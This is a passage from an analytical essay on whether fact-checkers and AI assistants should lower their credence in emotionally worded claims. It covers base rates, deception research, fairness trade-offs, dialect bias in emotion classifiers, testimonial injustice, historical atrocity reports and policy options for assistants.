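| PolitiFact statements | 47% | 57% | 0.010 | 0.005 |
| Facebook posts on contested topics | 15% | 21% | 0.004 | 0.085 |
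| Everyday news | 1% | 1.5% | 0.00002 | 0.24 |

Assigning emotional claims a 50% chance of being true works better than ignoring emotion for PolitiFact's statements, but far worse for everyday news, where considering emotion helps very little at best. If developers set an assistant's discount using fact-checked claims, it could therefore do well in their tests but badly for users who mostly ask about ordinary news.

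Even a much stronger clue than emotion performs poorly when falsehood is rare. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) tested a system that combines several detectors of AI-generated images. By the paper's figures, the system is nearly 15 times as likely to flag an AI-generated image as a real one. But if 1% of images were AI-generated, about nine in ten of its alerts would be false. Most of the ratios for emotion in earlier sections were between 1 and 2.

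The ratio might also differ for everyday claims. Fact-checkers choose true claims that sound doubtful, and these may be more emotional than a typical true report about a council meeting or a football match. If only 10% of ordinary true claims were highly emotional, compared with 30% of false ones, the ratio would be 3 instead of 1.5. But with a base rate of 1%, an emotional claim would still have only a 3% chance of being false.

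Mistakes about the base rate can be much larger than any reasonable emotion discount. According to Media Bias Detector, Americans believe that 65% of what they see on social media is misinformation. Someone who applied that figure to Facebook posts on contested topics would start with a credence of 35%, when it should be 85%. Applying a ratio of 1.5 to an emotional post would then lower their credence to 26%, instead of the correct 79%.

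### When the pattern changes

A ratio can also go out of date. The gap in tone between PolitiFact's false and accurate statements narrowed after 2019, and the people and platforms behind the statements changed almost completely. Schlicht compared the most common sources of false statements in 2010–2014 with those in 2020–2024 and found an overlap of 0.07, on a scale from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (identical lists). A ratio from the early period would be based mostly on politicians' statements, but a checker today would apply it mostly to social media posts.

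People who spread falsehoods deliberately could also write more calmly if they knew that an assistant distrusted emotional claims, and language models make this easy. *ConspEmoLLM-v2* (2025) warns that people may use such models to change the emotional tone of misinformation, while most research on detecting misinformation by its emotion has used only human-written text. Llama-3.1-8B has already accepted some fake celebrity stories that it had caught before they were put into neutral language.

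In the invented stream, 60 of the 200 false claims were highly emotional. If liars rewrote 20 of these in flat language, the ratio would fall from 1.5 to 1, and emotion would no longer be evidence of falsehood. If they rewrote 30, it would fall to 0.75, and emotional claims would be more reliable than calm ones:

| Invented example | False among emotional claims | False among calm claims |
|---|---|---|
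| Before liars adapt | 60 of 220 (27%) | 140 of 780 (18%) |
| After they rewrite 30 claims | 30 of 190 (16%) | 170 of 810 (21%) |

A checker who kept using the old ratio would give emotional claims a credence of 73% when the correct figure was now 84%. The penalty would be 0.013, compared with 0.002 for a checker who ignored emotion.

Adaptation probably wouldn't go this far everywhere. Many people who pass on a false claim believe it, so they have no reason to disguise it. Anyone who wants attention also has a reason not to write calmly. If each moral-emotional word brings 12% more shares, as the pooled studies of moral contagion suggest, a liar who removed three such words would lose nearly 30% of their shares. A discount could therefore do some good by forcing liars to choose between being believed and being shared, even if emotion stopped being informative. But truthful people would face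 the same choice, and the liars with most to gain from sounding calm, such as those planting false entries in a reference work, would lose nothing.

An emotion discount could make calm falsehoods more believable even if nobody changed how they wrote. A checker who lowers credence in emotional claims has to raise it in calm ones to keep the average right. With the correct discount, credence in calm claims rises from 80% to 82%. If the checker gives emotional claims only 50% credence, credence in calm claims has to rise to 88%, including the 140 of the stream's 200 false claims that are calm.

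Readers might make a similar mistake without doing any arithmetic. Kelk and colleagues describe the "implied-truth effect", in which labels on some false stories make unlabelled ones seem more legitimate. People who learn to treat outrage as a warning sign could likewise start to find claims without it more credible. This is a guess, since the research Kelk and colleagues cite concerns explicit labels, not tone.

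### When a discount is justified

The case for a discount is strongest when the reader has almost no other evidence. For example, someone might see a screenshot of a furious viral post about something that supposedly happened an hour ago, with no author's name, and have a few seconds to decide whether to forward it. The reader can't have already marked the post down for an unreliable source, so discounting it for emotion wouldn't count the same evidence twice. The post also comes from the kind of feed where researchers have measured emotion and falsehood together.

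Automated systems often face a similar lack of evidence. *Towards Real-Time Fake News Detection under Evidence Scarcity* (Wei, Luo and colleagues, 2025) tested three existing fact-checking systems on 3,487 news articles from June 2024 to September 2025. The systems answered "not enough information" for 33%, 46% and 50% of the articles.

Wei and colleagues' own system, EASE, uses tone only as a last resort. It first searches the web and checks whether the results are sufficient to judge the claim. If they aren't, a language model reasons from what it learned in training, and a second check assesses whether that reasoning is reliable. If it isn't, EASE looks for exaggerated, provocative or biased language. This order avoids most double counting, because EASE doesn't add tone to evidence it has already rated sufficient.

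One of their examples is the headline "SHOCKING MANHUNT: Trump in Peril as Deep State Assassins Hunt Conservatives!", for which there was no evidence either way. Most readers would doubt it, mainly because secret government assassins are improbable. A discount for emotion should cover only the extra doubt that the tone warrants.

For a viral post on a contested topic, 25% is a reasonable starting point for the chance of falsehood, since that is the rate Science Feedback found on TikTok. That figure already gives more weight to widely viewed posts, so the reader shouldn't make a further deduction because the post is popular. The discount then depends on which sense of "emotional" the reader can observe:

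| What the reader notices | Approximate likelihood ratio | Credence, starting from 75% |
|---|---|---|
| Negative wording | 1.1 | 73% |
| Outrage in the replies | 1.5 | 67% |
| Surprise in the replies | 2.0 | 60% |

At best, the evidence supports lowering credence by 2 to 15 percentage points. Even 15 may be too much, because the ratio of 2.0 for surprise comes from threads in which someone had already posted a link to a fact-check. Yi's ratio of 4.6 would lower credence to about 40%, but it depends on only 63 non-misleading messages.

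A discount of this size should rarely change a verdict. If a system has to answer "true" or "false" from only the base rate and the emotion, a ratio of 1.5 makes "false" the better guess only when at least 40% of the claims are false. On every platform that Science Feedback measured, the best guess for an emotional post would still be "true". Emotion looks more useful in tests where half of the articles are fake, because the same ratio raises the chance of falsehood from 50% to 60% and changes the answer.

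The discount should also disappear once the reader has better information. Suppose the reader of the screenshot has settled on 67% and then learns that the post came from an outlet whose claims are false 5% of the time, whatever their tone. The reader's credence should now be 95%. Keeping the ratio of 1.5 would lower it to 93%. For an outlet that is wrong half the time, whatever the tone, the same ratio would give 40% instead of 50%.

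## Who would bear the errors?

The Brier scores in the previous section are averages over many claims, so they can hide large differences between people. Some truthful people sound more upset than others, either because worse things have happened to them or because listeners misread the way they speak. An emotion discount would mostly harm these people. If listeners instead give emotional claims more credence, truthful people who stay calm are the ones harmed.

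### Do liars sound more emotional?

Most of the evidence so far concerns posts and articles. A tenant describing what her landlord did is giving personal testimony. Psychologists have studied testimony separately, by comparing people who lie with people who tell the truth.

In 2003, Bella DePaulo and colleagues pooled 116 studies of 158 possible cues to deception, such as fidgeting and looking away. The median difference between liars and truth-tellers was a tenth of a standard deviation. If half of all accounts were lies, a listener who relied on a cue of that size would be right about 52% of the time, on the bell-curve assumption used earlier. Emotional cues were slightly stronger. Liars made more negative statements and complaints, by 0.21 standard deviations, and seemed more nervous and tense, by 0.27. If 20% of truthful people score highly on each cue, the likelihood ratios are about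 1.3 and 1.4.

Some cues were stronger when liars had a good reason to succeed. Liars with an incentive spoke at a pitch 0.59 standard deviations higher than truth-tellers, but there was no clear difference without an incentive. Some researchers conclude that cues will be stronger still in police interviews, but truthful people there also have a lot at stake, and fear of being disbelieved could raise the pitch of their voices too. Pitch also can't be used to judge a written claim.

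*Are Computers Effective Lie Detectors?* (Hauch, Blandon-Gitlin and colleagues, 2015) pooled 44 studies in which computers counted the words in true and false accounts. Liars used more anger words, by 0.27 standard deviations, which again gives a likelihood ratio of about 1.4. They didn't differ significantly from truth-tellers in their use of words for anxiety, sadness or negative emotion overall. An angry account was therefore only slightly more likely to be a lie, and a frightened or grieving one was not detectably more likely.

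One of their results gives more support to an emotion discount. When people described something that had supposedly happened to them, liars used more negative emotion words than truth-tellers, by 0.37 standard deviations on one measure and 0.57 on another. The likelihood ratios are about 1.6 and 2.0, higher than nearly all the estimates for the wording of news and social media posts. The tenant's complaint is also a personal story, so these are the closest available figures to what an assistant would need.

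The figure is still risky to use, because experimenters had usually asked the liars to make something up. A fair test for the tenant would compare true and false stories about landlords who cut off the heating. Hauch and colleagues also examined how six features of the studies affected 25 cues, so a few large differences could easily have arisen by chance. More generally, simulations in *Lessons From Pinocchio* indicate that many published cues to deception may look far stronger than they are, because the studies were small and journals prefer to publish positive results.

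### Too calm to be believed

Discounting emotional claims risks giving distressed people too little credence, but people who judge testimony in person often make the opposite mistake. *A meta-analysis of the emotional victim effect for female adult rape complainants* (Nitschke, McKimmie and Vanman, 2019) pooled 20 studies with 3,128 participants, who included criminal justice professionals, members of the public and mock jurors. Participants found visibly distressed complainants more credible than those who controlled their emotions, though the effect was small to moderate.

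Nitschke and colleagues say that emotional demeanour is unrelated to a witness's honesty or accuracy. If so, the likelihood ratio for distress is 1, and a juror should ignore it. Nitschke told the University of Queensland (2019) that many complainants don't become distressed when giving evidence, and that cases often stop when police or prosecutors find a complainant unconvincing.

Suppose that 80% of complainants are telling the truth, and that 60% show distress among the truthful and untruthful alike. A juror is 84% confident that each distressed complainant is truthful and 74% confident that each composed one is. The juror's average confidence matches the true rate of 80%, but every truthful complainant who stays calm is believed six percentage points less than they should be because of their composure, which is unrelated to honesty in this example.

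Charged wording had the opposite effect on the headlines that Phillips and colleagues tested, probably because many people expect a rape complainant to cry but few expect a news headline to be emotional. A jury could therefore doubt a woman because she seemed too calm, and a fake news detector could flag her later post about the same assault because its wording was angry.

### Two groups that lie equally often

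Discounting emotional claims can also be unfair to one group, even if its members are as honest as another group's. Suppose groups A and B each make 1,000 claims, and 20% of each group's claims are false. Group B experiences more violence, so more of its true claims are intense. A checker flags every intense claim as doubtful.

| Invented example | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| True claims flagged (false alarms) | 160 of 800 (20%) | 400 of 800 (50%) |
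| False claims flagged | 60 of 200 (30%) | 100 of 200 (50%) |
| False among all flagged claims | 60 of 220 (27%) | 100 of 500 (20%) |

Group A is the same as the invented stream from the first section, with a likelihood ratio of 1.5. In group B the ratio is 1, so a flag is no evidence that a claim is false. The checker flags four true claims in group B for every false one, the same proportion it would get by flagging at random. Yet truthful people in group B are two and a half times as likely to be flagged as those in group A.

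If the checker uses group A's ratio for everyone, an intense claim from group B gets a credence of 73% when it should get 80%. This error affects half of the group's claims. The group's calm claims get 82%, which is slightly too high. The checker therefore favors calm liars in group B over distressed people who are telling the truth.

A checker might instead estimate the ratio from both groups together. Of the 720 intense claims, 160 are false, so the checker would give each intense claim a credence of 78%. This is calibrated overall, but it is five points too high for group A's intense claims and two points too low for group B's. A developer who tested calibration only on the combined stream would miss both errors.

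### When fairness criteria conflict

Unequal false alarms can be a sign of a dilemma in which fixing one kind of unfairness causes another. The best-known example is COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated black defendants as high risk nearly twice as often as white ones. Defenders of COMPAS replied that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both groups.

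Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that both sides could be right. In terms of flagged claims, her equation is:

false alarm rate = (share false ÷ share true) × (true ÷ false among flagged claims) × share of false claims caught

To see why it holds, suppose that a checker catches 60% of false claims and that half of the claims it flags are false. In a group with 200 false claims and 800 true ones, it catches 120 false claims. It must then also flag 120 true ones, which is 15% of the 800. In a second group, with 400 false claims and 600 true ones, it flags 240 of each, which is 40% of the true claims. The flag is equally reliable in both groups and catches the same share of false claims, but truthful people in the second group are more than twice as likely to be flagged.

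In Chouldechova's data, 51% of black defendants reoffended, compared with 39% of white defendants. The equation shows that if COMPAS had been equally reliable for both groups and had caught the same share of reoffenders in each, its false alarm rate would have been about 1.6 times as high for black defendants as for white ones. The actual gap was larger because COMPAS also missed a smaller share of black reoffenders.

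Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved a similar result for probabilities in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*. Applied to claims, the three conditions are that credences are calibrated within each group, that the average credence for true claims is the same in both groups, and that the average credence for false claims is also the same in both. All three can hold only if the checker can predict perfectly or the groups have the same base rate of true claims.

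The reasoning is short. Let *t* be the share of a group's claims that are true, *x* the average credence that the checker gives to true claims and *y* the average for false ones. If the checker is calibrated, the average credence over all claims equals the share that are true:

*tx* + (1 − *t*)*y* = *t*, so *y* = (1 − *x*) × *t* ÷ (1 − *t*)

Suppose credences are calibrated within each group, and true claims get an average credence of 90% in both. If 80% of one group's claims are true, its false claims must get an average of 40%. If 60% of the other group's claims are true, its false claims must get an average of 15%. The groups can match on both averages only if true claims get 100% and false claims get 0%, which requires perfect prediction.

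Group B's problem is different. Both groups make false claims equally often, so neither proof prevents the checker from treating them alike. Giving every claim a credence of 80% would meet all three conditions, and the checker would lose less than 1% in accuracy on group A's claims and gain accuracy on group B's. Using emotion only for group A would also be calibrated within each group, and truthful people would get almost the same average credence in both (80.2% in A and 80.0% in B). Group B loses out under the original rule because the checker uses a likelihood ratio that is wrong for group B's claims, a calibration error that can be corrected without making the checker less fair.

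A checker may not know which group a person belongs to, and many people would object to a system that used someone's race to decide whether to believe them. The type of event is a better guide, because the extra intensity in group B comes from reports of violence, not from who makes them.

Past disbelief can also produce differences in recorded base rates. If investigators wrongly reject some of group B's true claims, the records will overstate how many false claims group B makes. A checker who relied on those records would seem to face the dilemma that Chouldechova and Kleinberg et al. describe, even if the groups were equally honest.

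### When a model misreads the tone

Group B's true claims really are more intense, but a system can also penalise people who aren't upset if it mistakes their ordinary speech for anger.

Dorn, Chance and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger*, tested this on 875 tweets from Los Angeles. About half had many features of African American Vernacular English (AAVE), such as the double negative in "ain't got no". For those tweets, the team used only the emotion labels of African American annotators who spoke the dialect. Among tweets not labeled angry, the popular detector SpanEmo found anger in 25% of those with few or no AAVE features and 60% of those with many. GPT-4o-mini made this mistake less often than SpanEmo, but still made it 2.8 times as often for tweets with many AAVE features as for the others. It also missed joy four times as often in tweets with many AAVE features.

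If a checker used SpanEmo to apply an emotion discount, these misreadings would lower its credence in what the writers said. Suppose it starts with a credence of 80% and lowers it to 73% whenever SpanEmo detects anger. For writers who aren't angry, credence would fall by an average of 1.8 percentage points if they wrote in general American English and 4.4 if they wrote in AAVE. These losses are calculated from real error rates but are hypothetical, since Dorn and colleagues didn't ask any model whether the tweets were true.

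Their exact figures are uncertain because only three annotators spoke the dialect, and about a quarter of the AAVE tweets had a single annotator. The models are also old, and newer ones may understand the dialect better. But the team found a plausible cause. Swearing and slang built on swear words had more influence on the labels from the models and from annotators who didn't speak AAVE than on the labels from annotators who did.

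Systems that detect hate speech and abuse make similar mistakes. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) reports that models trained on widely used hate-speech datasets were up to twice as likely to label tweets in African American English offensive. Four other models handled harmless swearing almost perfectly but correctly classified only about 18% to 40% of friendly or proud uses of reclaimed slurs. Human labels are part of the cause. When researchers told annotators which dialect a tweet was probably in, the annotators became less likely to call it offensive.

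Telling a model to disregard race might not help. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) describes a study by Hofmann and colleagues in which language models expressed comparatively positive stereotypes about African Americans when a prompt mentioned race, but made negative judgements when only the dialect suggested it. In the persona experiments described earlier, models attributed more negative feelings to Black readers. A Black user could therefore face the error whether or not the system had been told their race.

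For gender, the direction of the error is harder to predict. *Automatic Classifiers Underdetect Emotions Expressed by Men* (Smirnov, Aroyehun and colleagues, 2026) used more than a million posts from TalkLife, a platform where people tag each post with their own mood. Word lists, trained classifiers and language models all made more mistakes on men's posts than on women's. They either labelled emotional posts as neutral or confused positive and negative feelings. In nearly half of the combinations of model and mood, this difference alone could make women seem at least 10% more likely than men to express a feeling that both expressed equally often. The difference was small for "angry" posts but among the largest for "furious" ones.

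None of these systems knew who had written the posts. An emotion discount based on them would probably fall more heavily on women, because the systems would miss more of the men's anger. But *Angry Men, Sad Women* (2024) found that all five language models it tested tended to link anger with men and sadness with women when the prompt mentioned gender. With such models, a discount for anger could fall more heavily on men. Human readers aren't a neutral standard either. In a separate dataset that Smirnov and colleagues examined, people misjudged the emotion in 27.8% of cases when the writer was a man and 23.6% when the writer was a woman.

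### When is disbelief an injustice?

A truthful person who loses seven percentage points of credence has reason to complain, but it isn't obvious that anyone has wronged them. Fricker (2007), in *Testimonial Injustice*, argues that when prejudice leads a hearer to give a speaker less credibility than they deserve, the hearer wrongs the speaker as someone who knows things.

Fricker's first example comes from the film *The Talented Mr Ripley*. Marge Sherwood correctly suspects that Tom Ripley has murdered her fiancé, Dickie. Dickie's father, Herbert Greenleaf, replies, "Marge, there's female intuition, and then there are facts." Fricker accepts that Greenleaf may mean well, since he sees how distressing the situation is for Marge. But he treats her suspicion as a product of being a woman, so he doesn't consider whether she has evidence.

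Fricker says that hearers must match the credibility they give a speaker to the evidence that the speaker is telling the truth. This rule allows a discount for emotion when emotion is evidence that a claim is false. Lowering the credibility of a viral post by two percentage points for its negative wording is not unjust if the evidence supports a discount of that size. The rule forbids the discount in group B, where emotion isn't evidence of anything.

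Even there, Fricker would not necessarily call the error testimonial injustice. She excludes innocent mistakes and careless ones that involve no moral fault. Her example is a philosopher who searches the web carelessly, mistakes a fellow ethicist for a medical doctor and so takes his views on ethics less seriously. On this account, a developer who copies a likelihood ratio from viral posts and applies it to tenants has made a mistake but hasn't necessarily wronged anyone in Fricker's sense. That defence becomes much weaker if the developer learns that the system classifies a dialect as angry and still leaves the system in place.

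It is also unclear whose prejudice is at fault when a model has learned the pattern from its training data. Fricker argues that power can operate through a whole social system without any one person exercising it, as when a group gradually stops voting because its members have come to think politics isn't for people like them. Truthful AAVE speakers could similarly lose credibility through many annotators' small misreadings, even if no one intended it.

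Other philosophers add that hearers can be prejudiced against what someone says as well as against the person saying it. A reader might, for example, dismiss every report of police violence no matter who makes it. Removing prejudice about race and gender would not fix this problem. Doubting a claim too much because its content is emotional would be the same kind of prejudice.

*The Aptness of Anger* (Srinivasan, 2018) begins with a 1965 debate between the writer James Baldwin and the conservative William F. Buckley. Baldwin described what slavery and segregation had done to black Americans. Buckley didn't dispute the facts, but warned that anger about them would make things worse. Srinivasan replies that anger can be counterproductive and still be apt, meaning a fitting response to how things are.

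Anger is apt only if the angry person knows of a genuine moral violation, is angry because of it, and is angry in proportion to it. Srinivasan objects to treating anger purely as something to explain. A bigot who says that a woman is angry because she is "shrill" gives a cause for her anger and avoids asking whether she has a reason for it. An assistant that treated every furious complaint as an attempt to manipulate would also explain the anger without asking whether there was a reason for it.

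However, a fact-checker can't use the aptness of anger to decide whether a claim is true, because judging aptness requires knowing the facts first. A courier who knew in 2018 that tips were covering guaranteed pay could be aptly angry about it, but anger about the Reddit hoaxer's "desperation score" couldn't be apt, because the score didn't exist. Srinivasan would say that if readers had good reason to believe the hoax, their anger was excusable but still inapt.

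Srinivasan argues that victims suffer "affective injustice" when they must choose between responding fittingly to a wrong and improving their situation. An emotion discount gives the courier a similar choice between expressing anger and being believed a little more. Srinivasan considers the reply that people are free to feel angry as long as they speak or write calmly, which depends on how far a feeling can be separated from its expression. Writing calmly about a serious wrong also takes effort and skill, and people with both would have an advantage unrelated to their honesty.

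*Reframing Affective Injustice* is more cautious. It agrees that unjust norms about emotion exist, but argues that anger can easily lead people astray even in a good cause, and that it is difficult to say that anger can be apt. This is a fair warning against treating anger as a sign that a claim is true, but it doesn't justify treating anger as a sign that the claim is false, because people can make a bad decision out of anger and still be right about what happened.

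### Credulity has victims too

People who believe distressing claims too readily can do as much harm as people who doubt them. In Fricker's main example, from Harper Lee's novel *To Kill a Mockingbird*, an all-white jury in Alabama in 1935 convicts Tom Robinson, a black man, of raping Mayella Ewell, a white woman. Fricker uses the case to show what happens when a jury disbelieves a truthful man because of his race. But the jury also believes a false accuser, who weeps as she gives evidence.

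When two people's accounts conflict, believing one more means believing the other less. A rule of believing distressed people would have convicted Robinson, but the opposite rule would have acquitted him only by luck and would have failed the next distressed woman who told the truth. Physical evidence should have decided the case. Whoever beat Ewell had led with his left fist, and Robinson's left arm was disabled.

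The same applies to group B's 500 intense claims. A checker who accepts them all will accept 100 false claims, some of which may ruin an innocent person, while one who rejects them all will turn away 400 truthful people. People can reasonably disagree about which outcome is worse. But the checker can't use emotion to reduce one kind of error without increasing the other, because it is equally common among the true and false claims.

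### Two atrocity stories

In April 1917, British newspapers reported that Germany was boiling down the corpses of its own soldiers for fat. In 1925 the British foreign secretary publicly accepted the German government's statement that the story was false. By then, many people had come to regard atrocity reports in general as propaganda. This was an overcorrection, because the German army really had killed about 6,500 civilians in Belgium and France, as the historians John Horne and Alan Kramer document in *German Atrocities, 1914*.

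Walter Laqueur's *The Terrible Secret* and Deborah Lipstadt's *Beyond Belief* describe how this memory affected early reports of the Holocaust. In June 1942, the Daily Telegraph reported that Germany had murdered 700,000 Polish Jews, some of them in mobile gas chambers. Laqueur points out that the same newspaper had reported in 1916 that Austria and Bulgaria had murdered 700,000 Serbs, some with poison gas. The 1916 story was false, so readers who remembered it had some reason to hesitate to believe the 1942 report, which was true.

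That August, Gerhart Riegner of the World Jewish Congress sent a telegram from Geneva about a plan to kill all the Jews in German-controlled Europe. He said he could not confirm the information, but that his informant was generally reliable and had close connections with the highest German authorities. American officials considered it a wild rumour and at first didn't pass it on to the Jewish leader it was meant for. They confirmed the killings to him only in late November. Officials doubted the telegram despite its flat language because they were reacting to the enormity of what it described.

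In August 1943, a senior British intelligence official, Victor Cavendish-Bentinck, advised against publicly endorsing reports of gas chambers. He wrote that the reports reminded him of the 1917 corpse story, which he called a "grotesque lie", and noted that it had led people to dismiss true accounts of German crimes. He made the same mistake with the gas chamber reports, which were true. Britain and the United States removed the mention of gas chambers from a joint declaration.

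Memories of the First World War were only part of the reason. Cavendish-Bentinck also wrote that Jews tended to exaggerate German atrocities, which is the kind of prejudice Fricker describes. Nothing like the Holocaust had happened before, so even unprejudiced people found it hard to imagine. In January 1943, a month after the Allies had officially condemned the extermination, Gallup asked Americans about reports that two million Jews had been killed. Only 47% thought the reports were true, and 29% thought they were just a rumour.

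In 1990, many people believed a false atrocity story. That October, after Iraq had invaded Kuwait, a 15-year-old girl known only as Nayirah tearfully told a group of members of the US Congress that she had volunteered at a hospital in Kuwait and seen Iraqi soldiers take babies out of incubators and leave them on the floor to die. President George H. W. Bush repeated the story several times. Amnesty International supported it in a report that December, and several senators cited it before the Senate voted 52 to 47 in January 1991 to authorise war. Nobody can know whether the vote would have gone differently without the story.

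The journalist John R. MacArthur revealed in 1992 that Nayirah was the daughter of Kuwait's ambassador to the United States. His book *Second Front* describes how a public relations firm working for a group funded by the Kuwaiti government helped prepare her testimony. Amnesty had withdrawn its support in April 1991, after its investigators found no reliable evidence for the story. Iraqi forces did torture and kill people in Kuwait, so it was hard to tell the false account from true ones by how terrible it was.

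Discounting Nayirah's testimony by a justifiable amount because it was emotional would have made little difference to someone who believed her. Her surname would have been much more informative, but the organisers had withheld it, saying they needed to protect her family in Kuwait.

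## What should a fact-checker or assistant do with a highly emotional claim?

A fact-checker can respond to a highly emotional claim in several ways besides believing it less. The table compares five policies, which can be combined. The best combination is probably to ignore emotional wording when judging how likely the claim is to be true, but to use the claim's likely effects to decide how soon to check it.

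| Policy | Accuracy | Fairness to truthful people | How someone could game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore emotion | Loses very little | Treats calm and upset people alike | Changing tone gains nothing |
| Make a small adjustment when nothing else is known | Gains very little, if the ratio is right | Costs upset people a few points of credence | Write calmly |
| Check emotional claims first | Doesn't change credence | Good if checks are fast, bad if platforms hold posts back meanwhile | Flood the queue with outrage |
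| Restate the claim neutrally and judge that | Good if the restatement keeps every assertion | Protects people whose ordinary speech sounds angry | Put the false part in a loaded word that the restatement drops |
| Withhold a verdict and say what is missing | Avoids wrong verdicts but gives fewer right ones | Unfair if emotion is the trigger | Make claims that nobody can check |

### Ignoring emotion or adjusting for it

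A checker who ignores emotion loses little accuracy. In the invented stream from the first section, the loss was less than 1%, and the checker didn't need a likelihood ratio that could be out of date.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, similarly says that on objective questions, the facts in an answer "should not differ based on how the user's question is phrased". This rule appears in a passage about models that flatter users or agree with them too easily, so it doesn't clearly cover a furious post that a user pastes in and asks about.

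The main objection to ignoring emotion is that a checker can't ignore all of it. The Reddit hoaxer's claim included a company listening to its drivers cry, and anyone judging the claim has to consider how likely that is. A checker can ignore only the emotion in the wording and in the reaction to it. Doing so also discards a little information about an anonymous screenshot, when the reader has almost no other evidence.

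This argument supports a small adjustment, which the evidence limits to between 2 and 15 percentage points for a viral post on a contested topic. But users of an assistant might not notice it. OpenAI tells its models to express uncertainty in phrases such as "I think" or "it might be", and to avoid percentages unless someone asks for them. A model that moved from 75% to 73% would probably give the same answer. The developer would also have to measure the ratio, keep it current and stop the model from applying it once the source is known. Ignoring emotional wording is therefore the better default for an assistant. A system that ranks thousands of posts by their chance of being false could make more use of small differences.

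### Deciding what to check first

Emotion is more useful for choosing which claims to check than for judging whether they are true. Suppose a furious post has a 10% chance of being false and will reach 100,000 people, while a calm one has a 50% chance of being false and will reach 1,000. If readers believe whatever they see, the furious post will mislead 10,000 people on average and the calm one 500. The furious post deserves checking first even though it is probably true, but that priority is no reason to lower the estimated chance that it is true below 90%.

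Checking a true claim can also prevent harm. If a furious post about contaminated baby formula is true, parents need someone to confirm it quickly.

Emotional intensity can help a fact-checker choose which claims to check even when it is not evidence of falsehood (a likelihood ratio of exactly 1). Suppose 200 of 1,000 claims are highly emotional, 20% of both the emotional and the calm claims are false, and each emotional claim reaches twice as many people as a calm one. A checker with time for 100 claims will find about 20 false ones, whether they pick at random or pick only emotional claims. If they pick at random, about four of the 20 will be emotional, and the 20 will have the combined audience of 24 calm claims. If they pick only emotional claims, the 20 will have the combined audience of 40 calm claims.

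Fact-checkers' published rules already rank claims by their effects. Full Fact's *How we fact check* gives priority to claims with the most potential to harm people's lives. In *The commitments of the Code of Principles*, the International Fact-Checking Network asks members to select claims mainly by reach and importance. For *The truth game*, Cazzamatta (2025) interviewed 40 fact-checkers and analysed 3,154 debunking articles from eight countries. She found three prerequisites for checking a claim: it must be the kind of claim anyone could verify, enough data and resources must be available, and it must have spread widely.

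*Fact-checking what matters* (Cunliffe-Jones, 2026) describes a more detailed method, which fact-checkers in Europe, Africa and the Middle East have been trying since 2024. The checker asks whether a claim would give people a substantially false understanding, whether enough people believe it to cause a particular harm, and whether those people have the means and motivation to act. The number of believers needed varies, from one for the attack on the Washington restaurant in the "Pizzagate" conspiracy theory to thousands for a damaging boycott. A brief emotional reaction doesn't count as a harm, so outrage alone wouldn't give a claim higher priority.

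When checkers using the method have no direct evidence of whether people believe a claim, they look at five features thought to make it more credible, including its emotional impact. The evidence cited for this feature is the original moral contagion study, which counted retweets and didn't measure belief. Since charged wording tends to lower belief slightly, it is a better guide to how far a claim will spread than to how many people will believe it. Cunliffe-Jones also says researchers still need to compare the method's predictions with what actually happens.

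Checking emotional claims first can later make emotion look like stronger evidence of falsehood than it is. Suppose a fact-checker investigates all the emotional claims in the first section's stream but only 10% of the calm ones. They will find 60 emotional falsehoods and 14 calm ones, so 81% of the falsehoods they find will be emotional, compared with 30% of all the falsehoods in the stream. A developer who compared the falsehoods found with ordinary true claims, of which 20% are emotional, would calculate a likelihood ratio of about 4 when the real one is 1.5. Choosing the calm claims at random and counting each one ten times would correct this. Random checks of calm claims also make it harder for someone to keep fact-checkers busy with outrageous nonsense while calmer falsehoods go unchecked.

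Moving emotional claims to the front of the fact-checking queue can penalize them if a platform restricts posts while they wait. A courier's true complaint would then spread less because it was angry, however likely the checker thought it was to be true.

### Restating the claim neutrally

A checker could restate "these crooks are robbing their drivers" neutrally as "the company keeps part of its drivers' tips" and judge that sentence instead. This removes insults, capital letters and features of dialect that a model might mistake for anger. Small detectors trained on neutralised text have performed well, though nobody has ruled out that neutralising the text hurt their performance.

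AI developers already ask for neutral language in their models' own answers. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith), which Anthropic uses to shape the behaviour of its Claude models, calls for neutral terms over politically loaded ones where possible. OpenAI tells its models to avoid subjective terms on sensitive topics unless they are quoting someone or citing a source.

But loaded words often carry part of the claim. "Murdered" means that the killing was intentional, which "killed" doesn't, and "cover-up" means that someone hid something deliberately. The tenant's complaint that her landlord cut off the heating to force her out might be carelessly restated as "the heating stopped working in January", which leaves out the landlord's action and his motive. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the heating was off and, if it was, a 50% chance that the landlord did it to force her out.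 Her full accusation has a 45% chance of being true, but a checker who judged only the restatement would say 90%.

The remedy is to list the assertions separately, including any about intention, knowledge or scale. "Robbing" becomes the assertion that the company took money it knew it owed to drivers. "Crooks" adds nothing, so the checker can drop it. Some cases need judgement, since people also use "cover-up" loosely for any slow response. Keeping the original next to the list lets a second person see what the checker left out.

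Neutral wording can also mislead a model, as it did when Llama-3.1-8B judged fake celebrity stories. A system with that weakness would assign too high a probability to claims it had restated neutrally. A developer could at least detect the error by comparing those probabilities with how often the restated claims turned out to be true.

### Withholding a verdict

Sometimes a fact-checker or assistant should say that nobody can tell yet whether the claim is true. OpenAI ranks the possible outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. The ranking doesn't include how much worse each outcome is than the one before it, so it isn't enough to determine when a model should decline to answer.

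With invented scores of 2, 1, 0, −2 and −10, it can. If the model's best guess has a probability *p* of being right, then

hedged answer = *p* − 2(1 − *p*)

confident answer = 2*p* − 10(1 − *p*)

The model should withhold a verdict when *p* is below 67%, give a hedged answer when it is between 67% and 89%, and give a confident answer when it is above 89%. Both thresholds would be higher if wrong answers did more damage, for example because a user might stop taking a medicine.

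Emotion should affect this calculation only if it changes *p*. A checker who has the same credence in two claims but withholds a verdict only on the angry one is still discounting that claim for its emotion. Truthful people who are upset would then get fewer confirmations than truthful people who are calm.

Askell and Carlsmith also object to "epistemic cowardice", meaning deliberately vague answers that avoid controversy or placate people. This criticism fairly applies to a checker who has read DoorDash's settlement and still calls the tips story "disputed", but not to one who lacks evidence and says which document would settle the matter.

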